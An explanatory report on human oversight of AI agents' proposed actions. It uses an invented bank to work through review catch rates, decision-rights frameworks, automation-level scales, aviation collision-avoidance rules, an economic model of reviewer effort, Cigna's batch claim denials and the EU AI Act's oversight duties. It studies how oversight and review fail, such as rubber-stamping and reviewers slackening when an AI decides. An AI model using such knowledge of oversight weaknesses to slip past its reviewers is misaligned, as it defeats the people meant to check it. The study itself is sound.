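# Deciding on actions that AI systems propose: who has the final say, and how a person can tell whether the proposal is right

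## From an AI system's proposal to an action

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people examine what an AI system proposes, and accept, change or reject it. The proposal may be a diagnosis, a refund, a change to a computer program or the release of a defendant on bail. The practice is older than today's systems, and much of its vocabulary comes from aircraft automation, remotely operated robots and weapons. The problem has changed because many organisations now run AI agents, which produce proposals faster than people can read them. An agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a customer database or a payment system.

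A *proposal* is an action that an AI system recommends or is about to take, before anyone has accepted it. A *reviewer* is the person who examines the proposal. The *final say* is the recognised right to accept, change or reject it, which the reviewer may or may not have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that standard, having a reviewer on staff is little evidence of effective oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly argues that current guidelines and interfaces tell users to audit and double-check but give them almost no means of doing so.

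### One proposal, step by step

This section uses an invented bank as its example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The bank's AI agents handle disputed card payments, fee refunds, account freezes and repayment plans, and together they propose 2,000 actions a day. Twenty of these are wrong, and nobody at the bank knows which. Ten reviewers have 300 minutes each a day, which gives them ninety seconds per proposal if they look at every one.

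The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Bank of Singapore uses AI agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. The agents draw on tax filings, company reports and property documents. Human reviewers validate and approve each memo, and the agents have no authority to accept a customer.

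Suppose a customer of the invented bank reports a 180-euro card payment that she says she never made. The first step happened months earlier, when someone framed the problem by deciding which records the agent would see, which actions it could propose and what would count as a good outcome. Now the agent proposes a refund. A reviewer or another program checks the proposal against the evidence. Whoever has the final say accepts it, changes it or turns it down, and any decision that departs from the proposal is called an *override*. The payment system then carries out any refund. Later the bank observes the result, if there is one. Some agents also stop mid-task to ask permission for a single action, a request called an *approval prompt*.

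The first and last steps in this sequence, framing and observation, get less attention than they deserve. Framing limits the reviewer's options before the review begins. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that even a system that only gives recommendations has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from it, so the person who decides is choosing among options the system has shaped. If the bank's agent can propose only "refund" or "refuse", a reviewer with ninety seconds will seldom think of a third option. Observation catches some mistakes more readily than others. A customer who wrongly loses 180 euros complains, but one who wrongly receives that amount usually does not, so the bank may never learn of the mistake.

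Separating the steps also helps to locate a failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and gives a different test for each. A prediction should be accurate and fair, and a recommendation should rest on legitimate grounds. The test for a decision is whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgement or acted by reflex. For an execution, the tests are whether the system had permission to act and whether anyone can undo the result.

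### Who may decide, and who can tell

A person in this sequence is usually called "a human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the term to several traditions that gave the human different roles. In aviation, the human was there to prevent accidents; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise the use of force; and in machine learning, to make corrections that would improve the model. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, add that "loop" can mean either sending a colleague information without expecting a reply or, as in an engineer's control loop, sending instructions back to the machine.

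So the phrase conflates the right to stop an action with the ability to recognise that it needs stopping. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, distinguish these as causal power and epistemic access. Causal power means that the person can change the outcome, which a broken stop button would not let them do. Epistemic access means understanding the situation well enough to see the risk and know which action would reduce it. They add that the person also needs enough self-control to stay attentive and follow a decision through, and intentions that fit the role.

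Each gap has occurred in public administration. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, whatever its members knew. Between 2014 and 2019, job-centre advisers in Poland could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads, little training and outputs that were hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, the EDPS concludes that staff had both the power and the understanding to intervene. But management wanted volume, and many notices went out without proper review.

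In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, or the final say, from *real authority*, which is effective control over what happens. For example, every project that a subordinate proposes might need a manager's approval, though only the subordinate has studied the projects. If the manager rejects a proposal and substitutes a guess, the replacement may well be worse. As long as the two want roughly similar things, the manager therefore does best to approve what the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority, and the manager has only formal authority.

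The manager in this story is sensible to sign, because the subordinate knows more. Aghion and Tirole, who built an economic model of this situation, find that overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority because they leave the superior less time to learn. An AI system that has read every record on an account is in the subordinate's position. What the reviewer can do about this depends on how much time, money and skill it takes to establish whether a proposal is right. A reviewer with ninety seconds per proposal can confirm that a disputed payment appears on the statement, but establishing who made it may take an hour.

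Reasonable deference of this kind differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, but both lead to many approvals. Police officers in Durham, in the north of England, kept the final decision when their force introduced a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, and the EDPS reports that they frequently followed it. This could mean that they had stopped thinking or that the tool was usually right. To find out, one would have to look at the cases in which the tool was wrong and the officers could have known it.

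### Three positions for the human

In 2019, an expert group wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission that named three arrangements: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the group defined human-in-the-loop as a human being able to intervene at every stage of the system's life. Few people now use the phrase that way, and later writers often replace "in command" with "over the loop".

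Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process halts, the person is in the loop. If the action goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop. An approval requirement and a short veto window can look almost the same on a screen, but when the reviewer is away, actions wait for approval under the first and go ahead under the second. A person whose sign-off is required is still in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. The table applies this test to all three positions, and its last column follows Darapaneni and colleagues.

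| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | No action happens | Approval becomes a reflex as volume rises |
| On the loop | Watches, and stops or changes actions | The action goes ahead | Attention fades, or alerts pile up |
| Over the loop | Sets rules beforehand and reviews totals afterwards | Every action within the rules goes ahead | Harm to individuals comes to light late |

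One person can hold all three positions towards the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance.

Organisations also mix these positions, usually according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether they can reverse it. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorted its internal IT requests. About 60 per cent, such as password resets, don't need an engineer. The agent proposes an action, the employee who made the request confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must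 approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. For each type of request, Dayos also considered whether a person could realistically review it at each step. Organisations can easily forget to check this when they write a policy that requires human approval.

### What "right" can mean

Reviewers need to know what counts as "wrong" before they can look for wrong proposals. IMDA's list of what can go wrong with agents includes erroneous, unauthorised and unfair actions, which correspond fairly closely to three meanings of "right".

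A proposal can be right in three senses. It can be *factually correct*, for example about whether the customer made a payment, which evidence could in principle settle. It can be *within the rules*, meaning that the agent had permission to issue a refund of that size and that the bank's policy and the law allow it. A factually correct proposal can still break these rules. Finally, a proposal can be *best by the aims of the person affected*. A repayment plan may rest on accurate figures and comply with every policy, yet leave a customer short of rent one month when a slightly longer plan would not have.

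The last meaning is the hardest to check, partly because people disagree about what is best and partly because many outputs have no single correct version to compare them with. Mitchell and colleagues note this problem with long texts and code. The last meaning also raises the question of whose aims the reviewer serves. The EDPS cites experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested, with 1,400 professionals, whether human oversight corrects biased AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

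Fairness can fall under more than one of the three meanings, because it can be a legal rule or something that the people affected want. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and point out that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Some unfairness shows up only across many cases. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated a lender's agent that guessed customers' sex from their names. Among accounts with the same risk, the agent proposed adverse action about six percentage points more often when it guessed that the holder was a woman. The researchers built that bias into the simulation, so the figure doesn't estimate what real lenders do. But a reviewer who opened any one of the simulated files with a proposed adverse action would have found a risky account and a plausible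 proposal, so approving each action cannot replace reviewing totals.

At the invented bank, a proposal counts as wrong if it fails in any of the three senses. Twenty of the day's proposals are wrong by this definition.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any check works, whether a person or a program carries it out. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals that the check stops. The *false alarm rate* is the share of right proposals that it stops. Suppose the bank's reviewers produce these counts in a day:

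| | Wrong proposals | Right proposals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 15 | 99 | 114 |
| Let through | 5 | 1,881 | 1,886 |
| All | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The reviewers caught 15 of the 20 wrong proposals, a catch rate of 75 per cent. They also stopped 99 of the 1,980 right ones, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. This means that 99 of the 114 proposals they stopped were fine. Errors are so rare at this bank that even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than catches. Each false alarm also has a downside, such as delaying a refund or taking up a second reviewer's time.

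A single accuracy figure would hide all this. The reviewers judged 1,896 of 2,000 proposals correctly, or 94.8 per cent. A reviewer who approved every proposal without reading it would have scored 99 per cent without catching any of the wrong ones.

The bank cannot fill in the table from its ordinary records because it does not know which twenty proposals were wrong. One way to estimate the catch rate is to mix *planted errors*, proposals known to be wrong, in with the real ones and count how many planted errors the reviewers stop.

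The catch rate and the false alarm rate have to be read together. Langer and colleagues explain why using signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out faint signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong from right, from response bias, which is how much evidence they want before they raise an alarm. Suppose the bank's manager urges the reviewers to be stricter, and they now stop 18 of the 20 wrong proposals but also 396 of the right ones. The catch rate has risen to 90 per cent and the false alarm rate to 20 per cent. A manager who saw only the catch rate could easily mistake the reviewers' greater readiness to refuse proposals for a better ability to spot wrong ones.

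## Assigning the decision to a person or to the AI system

Before the bank measures how well its reviewers check proposals, it has to decide which proposals should wait for review. A 15-euro fee refund and a repayment plan for a family in debt should not get the same ninety seconds of a reviewer's time. The bank can start by sorting its decisions into types and choosing how people and the AI system will share the work for each type. It then has to consider how that choice will change the effort people put in.

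### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) sort business decisions by *ambiguity* and *risk*, using a grid they call the AI Decision Matrix. They developed it at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, which member companies fund. Ambiguity is how unclear the data leave the answer, and risk is how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. If a low-risk decision turns out to be wrong, it does little damage and the company can reverse it. A wrong high-risk decision does serious financial, operational or reputational damage and is often harder to reverse.

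The researchers also split each decision into three activities. *Framing* came before the agent's proposal in the bank example. *Acting* runs from gathering information to carrying out the approved steps. *Learning* means monitoring the results, answering for them and updating the system.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People, who write the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
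| Consequential | Low | High | Leaders, who set limits and the tolerance for risk | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the AI system |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together, as the work proceeds | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams who use the AI |
| Strategic | High | High | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors |

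In all four types, people do at least some of the framing. An organisation that left all of it to the AI could give away most of the decision even if a person made every choice.

The matrix's worked examples come from One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. One routine decision there is choosing the audience for a marketing campaign. An agent turns a marketer's request into a database query, so building an audience now takes 60 per cent less time. Marketing teams still review each audience before a campaign starts, but may stop as they gain confidence in the agent.

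Even when an action is consequential, the researchers do not always require a person to review it. One NZ lets AI agents upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets, and agents resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions that customers ask in its app. The company concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Instead, its leaders set one absolute rule, that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used it to decide which interactions need a person in the loop. New agents start with small groups of customers.

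One NZ's example of a strategic decision is how to manage power use across its phone network. Fifteen agents analyse network data and other agents combine their findings, but people lead the decision because it involves weighing reliability and customer experience against cost.

A decision can change type over time, and a company that sorts its agents only once, at launch, would miss the change. One NZ's marketing teams first had agents draft campaign content, which is exploratory because a person can fix a bad draft before it does harm. The teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end and adapt to customers' behaviour. Sebastian and colleagues count this as a shift from exploratory to strategic.

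Every agent at One NZ must have a named business owner before it goes live. The owner answers for the agent's results, tests its accuracy and improves it over time. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader based in the AI team developed it and looked after it day to day. Burrows (2026), a manager of One NZ's AI programme, writes in *There is no simple guide to AI transformation, just adaptable leaders* that the people running the business should own agents and their outcomes. Such owners seldom see individual proposals, so their job is to notice when an agent's results drift and change the agent.

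The matrix is based on 30 interviews (29 according to a note under the grid) with 27 executives at nine global companies. The executives included chief information officers and heads of AI, who have some reason to describe their own programmes favourably. The researchers report no comparison of error rates between companies that sort decisions this way and companies that don't. So the matrix is better evidence of how experienced managers think about the problem than of what prevents mistakes.

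### Five of the bank's proposals

The table below sorts five proposals from the invented bank. It also scores whether the bank can undo the action and how long a reviewer needs to tell whether the proposal is right, which the matrix either treats as part of risk or leaves out.

| Proposal | Type in the matrix | Can the bank undo it? | Time to check | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a 15-euro late fee | Routine | Yes | 1 minute | The agent acts, and the bank audits a sample |
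| Refund a disputed card payment of 180 euros | Exploratory | Partly | 1 hour | The agent pays up to a limit, and a reviewer takes the rest |
| Freeze an account after a login from a device on the bank's fraud list | Consequential | Yes, but the harm grows by the hour | 20 minutes | The agent freezes at once, and a reviewer looks within the hour |
| Send 6,000 euros to an account at another bank after a shop confirms a double charge | Consequential | Hardly | 2 minutes | A reviewer approves each payment |
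| Set a repayment plan for a customer in arrears | Strategic | Partly | 40 minutes | A person decides, and the agent advises |

The freeze and the 6,000-euro payment are the same type in the matrix, but they should be handled differently. The agent should freeze the account before a person reviews the decision, because a thief could empty the account during a twenty-minute check and a reviewer can quickly lift a mistaken freeze. The payment should require a person's approval, because confirming the double charge takes only two minutes and the money will be hard to recover once it reaches another bank.

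Scoring how much work it takes to check a proposal also reveals two kinds of ambiguity. The refund is ambiguous because the bank's data don't show whether the customer made the 180-euro payment. An hour's work would probably settle that, and whether that hour is worthwhile depends on how often such refunds turn out to be wrong. A repayment plan stays ambiguous however long the reviewer works on the file, because reasonable people can disagree about which plan is best. Talking to the customer would help more than gathering more records. The label "exploratory" fits the refund badly in any case, because the bank is not experimenting.

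Sebastian and colleagues describe high risk mainly as damage to the company. By that definition, a repayment plan that leaves one customer short of rent would be low-risk, because it costs the bank almost nothing. The repayment plan appears as strategic in the table only because the table also counts harm to the customer.

### Four arrangements and two scales

The bank can choose from four broad arrangements. A person can make the decision with advice from the AI. The AI can act unless someone vetoes the action within a set time. It can act within limits and refer all other decisions to a person. Or it can act alone while the bank audits the results afterwards. The law rules out some of these arrangements for some decisions.

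Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles. Inagaki (2003) gives a simplified version in *Adaptive Automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for the human. It always reports the action afterward at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human. According to Inagaki, the human keeps the final authority only up to level 5.

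Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They range from the operator, who directs all the work and calls on the agent for help, to the observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to grade the agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter governance as autonomy rises. The bank's four arrangements fit the two scales roughly as follows.

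| Arrangement | Level of automation (1978) | Level of agent autonomy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on advice | 2 to 5 | 1, user as operator |
| The AI acts unless someone vetoes | 6 | No exact match |
| The AI acts within limits and refers the rest | 7 within the limits, 4 or 5 outside them | 4, user as approver |
| The AI acts, and people audit afterwards | 7 to 9 | 5, user as observer |

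The match is rough because the scales measure different things. The ten levels describe a single decision, while the five levels describe the user's role in a whole task. An agent that pays small refunds itself and refers large ones to a person is therefore at two of the ten levels at once. On the five-level scale, the agent turns to an "approver" only when it cannot continue, for example because it lacks a password, or when an action is consequential enough to need a signature. A person who must approve every step is near the bottom of that scale. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a record of "user approval" does not prove that a person reviewed the action.

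Level numbers mean little unless the scale is named. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one scale on which level 3 means that the AI acts as a collaborator, and another on which it means that the user acts as a consultant.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent is capable of. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a modest one run unattended on a simple task. So a new model's higher test score does not by itself justify loosening the bank's approval rules. To find the right level of autonomy, they suggest first running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding a little more human involvement in each round until the agent reaches a required success rate. The bank would learn how much help the agent needs, but not how much harm its remaining failures would do.

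Each arrangement depends on a condition that the bank can check in advance. A veto protects customers only if someone can check the proposal before the veto period ends. The 180-euro refund takes an hour to check, so a ten-minute veto period would be useless. When the agent may act within limits, the protection depends on who applies them. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. A 200-euro ceiling built into the payment system avoids that problem, but an instruction to refer "unusual" cases leaves the agent to decide what to refer.

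A single level of automation is often too coarse for a whole system. Following earlier work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, Inagaki distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A US National Research Council committee considering new air traffic control systems favoured heavy automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to make most of the decisions. For repayment plans, the bank could likewise have an agent assemble the whole file and a person choose the plan.

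The best level can also depend on what the organisation wants to improve. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the response to a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Relying on people to call for help can also fail. In a laboratory study that Inagaki cites, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. The engineer William Rouse had pointed out that a person with enough spare attention to supervise an aid could probably do the task without one.

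### A rule that gives the machine priority

Aviation goes further than any of the bank's arrangements by requiring pilots to follow a machine even when a human controller has told them to do the opposite. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS, or more generally ACAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If there is a risk of collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, one receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

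The rule became much firmer after two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the events. A Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo plane from Bergamo were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling the entire airspace from two workstations while his colleague rested. Work on the radar system had disabled the conflict warnings on his screen without his knowledge. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through by phone.

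At 21:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the advisory. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept descending, although the copilot questioned this twice. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32.

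The Tupolev crew had some reason to obey the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But in 1997 ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, had circulated training objectives under which pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes, along with the controller's late instruction and the night-time staffing. Unclear priority was especially dangerous because the advisories came as a pair, and the Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed.

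Three months after the accident, the bureau recommended that pilots should have to obey an advisory whatever the controller said. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. The controller takes that responsibility back when the crew has returned, or is returning, to its cleared route. Under UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot remains responsible throughout for avoiding a collision.

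In the seconds before a possible collision, the onboard system has priority because it has better information about where the other aircraft is. FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than the onboard system, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A pilot who looks out of the window may be watching the wrong aircraft. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls a timely response by the crew the most important single factor in how well the system performs.

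Levels of automation do not capture this change. In 2003 Inagaki classed TCAS advisories as suggestions, at level 4, because pilots could disregard one they were sure was wrong. The system still cannot move the controls, but pilots now have very little freedom to refuse. For comparison, Inagaki puts an automatic system for combat aircraft at level 6. It warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

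The account freeze is the only one of the bank's five proposals that resembles this case. There is little time to decide, and the agent has the relevant login data before anyone else. A person has time to check the other four proposals, so the bank needs to know whether that person will actually check them.

### Why people try less

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model of formal and real authority, in which a superior and a subordinate each work to find out which project is worth doing. In their version, an AI system does the superior's share of this work, at no extra cost once it exists. The superior, or "principal" in economics, only decides who gets the final say. In the bank's case, the principal is the bank and the subordinate is a reviewer.

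Several actions are possible, and at first nobody knows which is which. The reviewer's favourite action is worth *b* to the reviewer and α*B* to the bank. The bank's favourite is worth *B* to the bank and β*b* to the reviewer. Another action is so bad for both that neither would pick an action at random, and doing nothing is worth zero to each. The numbers α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how far the two sides' interests agree. If α is 1, both favourites are worth the same to the bank. If β is 0.5, the reviewer gets half as much from the bank's favourite as from their own, perhaps because it involves more paperwork.

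The bank first decides whether the reviewer or the AI has the final say. The reviewer then chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the reviewer's probability of discovering what each action is worth. The burden of this effort on the reviewer is *g*(*e*), which rises faster as *e* increases. The AI makes the same discovery with a probability *E* that everyone knows, and it recommends the action the bank prefers. The side without the final say can report its findings, with proof, and the other side then chooses an action.

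A reviewer with the final say who discovers the values will pick their own favourite. A reviewer who discovers nothing accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. When the AI has the final say, the bank's favourite goes ahead whenever the AI has found it, and the reviewer's findings count only when it has not. This gives the following expected payoffs:

| Who has the final say | Bank's payoff | Reviewer's payoff |
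|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*) |
| AI | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* | *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*) |

The reviewer adds effort until the cost of a little more equals its benefit. If *g*′(*e*) is this marginal cost, the reviewer stops where *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b* when the reviewer has the final say, and where *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b* otherwise.

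When the AI decides, the reviewer's work matters only if the AI has found nothing. If the AI finds the answer nine times in ten, the reviewer's work has one chance in ten of making any difference, so the reviewer does less of it. Athey and colleagues call this falling asleep at the wheel. A reviewer with the final say has more reason to work, but still less than a reviewer without an AI, because they can fall back on the AI's recommendation. The more often the AI finds an answer, and the better that answer suits the reviewer, the less the reviewer loses by not looking. Automation bias isn't needed to explain either case, since it is sensible to work less when the work brings less benefit.

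### Two worked cases

Suppose the disutility of effort *e* is *e*²/2, so its marginal disutility is *e*, and set *b* and *B* to 1. The reviewer's effort is then 1 − *E*β with the final say and 1 − *E* without it. Suppose the AI finds the answer half the time, so *E* is 0.5.

| | α = 1, β = 0.5 | α = 0.8, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort if the reviewer has the final say | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Effort if the AI has the final say | 0.50 | 0.50 |
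| Bank's payoff if the reviewer has the final say | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 | 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.68 |
| Bank's payoff if the AI has the final say | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70 |

When α is 1, the bank loses nothing if the reviewer picks their own favourite, so the extra effort that comes with authority only benefits the bank. When α is 0.8, the bank loses a fifth of the value whenever the reviewer's favourite replaces its own. If effort stayed at 0.50, giving the reviewer the final say would lower the bank's payoff by 0.05. The extra effort recovers only 0.03 of that, so the bank is still worse off.

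With these costs, and for any AI that sometimes finds the answer, the equations imply that the reviewer should have the final say if (1 − β)(α − *E*) is greater than (1 − α)(1 − *E*). The left side reflects the value of the extra effort, and the right side reflects what the bank loses when the reviewer follows their own preference. With α at 0.8 and *E* at 0.5, the reviewer should decide only if β is below two thirds. A reviewer who gets less out of the bank's favourite has a stronger claim to the final say because they work harder to avoid ending up with it.

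Athey and colleagues also give a shortcut formula for this family of costs. With quadratic costs, it would assign the final say to the AI in both cases. However, the formula inverts the ratio of the two effort levels, so it does not follow from their own payoffs and effort conditions. The figures above come from those payoffs and conditions.

The same equations imply that, without any AI, the reviewer in these examples would choose an effort of 1 and always find the answer. That would earn the bank 1 in the left-hand case and 0.8 in the right-hand one. Each figure is higher than both of the bank's payoffs in the same column, so in either case an AI that finds the answer half the time leaves the bank worse off, whoever decides. This is partly an artefact of the simple numbers, since no real reviewer always finds the answer. But Athey and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that a better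 AI can reduce the principal's payoff if people cut their effort sharply enough in response.

They distinguish four kinds of AI on this basis. If the AI has the final say and is good enough, the organisation should keep improving it until it replaces the person (*replacement AI*). If the person's effort still matters and drops sharply as the AI improves, the organisation may do better to leave the AI worse than it could be (*unreliable AI*). If the person has the final say and their effort hardly responds to the AI's quality, improving the AI helps (*augmentation AI*). The fourth kind is *antagonistic AI*, which the organisation deliberately biases towards choices the person dislikes, so that the person works harder to avoid them.

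Athey gave Miller (2020), a writer for Stanford's business school, the example of managers who prefer to hire people who look like them. An unbiased AI might provoke these managers into reading every application so that they could argue for their favourites. They would work harder but still be biased. Letting the AI overrule them would deal with the bias but leave the managers unmotivated.

Few banks could defend deliberately making an agent that handles customers' money worse. Planting errors for reviewers to catch might keep them alert with less risk, because the bank can remove the errors before any money moves.

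### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the AI either finds the bank's favourite action or has nothing to recommend, and the reviewer can tell which, so the AI is never wrong. Athey and colleagues add an extension in which the AI sometimes recommends a worse action, but one that is still better than doing nothing. The bank's agent, however, produces twenty wrong proposals a day that look like the other 1,980. Its reviewer needs effort mainly to find out whether the agent is mistaken, which the model does not include as a task.

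In the model, each side can also prove what it has found, and the other side can confirm it without spending any time. This is nearly true for the double charge, which takes a reviewer two minutes to check, but far from true for the disputed payment, which takes an hour. If checking takes a long time, the agent can gain real authority even when the reviewer has the final say.

Athey and colleagues set aside pay, job design and other ways of motivating people, so authority is the only source of motivation in their model. They consider a single decision, so the model does not cover reviewers losing skill over the years or learning where the agent tends to fail. Nobody has measured α or β for a bank's reviewers, so the payoffs above illustrate a mechanism but cannot be used to decide what the bank should do. Experiments are needed to measure how often people rightly or wrongly overrule real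 AI systems.

The model's most important omission for the bank is the limit on reviewers' time. In the model, a reviewer can always choose to work harder, but a reviewer with ninety seconds per proposal cannot spend forty minutes on a repayment plan, however strong the incentive. If the bank wants a person to decide on these plans, it has to free up reviewers' time elsewhere, for instance by no longer having anyone look at each 15-euro refund.

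## What the law requires of the person who decides

Whether the bank may stop reviewing every 15-euro refund is partly a legal question. The main rules on automated decisions apply to certain systems and decisions, mostly ones that can seriously harm an individual. Some require only that a person could step in, while others require that a person has actually considered the case. The difference matters most when reviewers sign off on cases faster than anyone could read them, as journalists reported happening at the American health insurer Cigna.

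### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a Cigna system called PxDx. The software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not accept. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so company doctors signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

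Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and checks the billing codes for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that it pays most of these claims automatically, and that the review never denies anyone care because it happens after treatment. If Cigna rejects a claim, the patient may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The ruling did not settle whether Cigna broke the law.

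Even if PxDx is not AI, the doctors who used it were in the same position as someone reviewing an AI system's proposals. The case is therefore a useful test of what each law would require, although EU law does not govern Cigna's American claims and some of the American rules came later.

### The EU AI Act: someone able to step in

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It includes systems that judge a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The bank's repayment plans might therefore count as high-risk, but its card refunds and account freezes probably would not.

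The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out how providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them. Providers must enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and bring it to a safe halt. The first group of abilities roughly matches what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the second what they call causal power.

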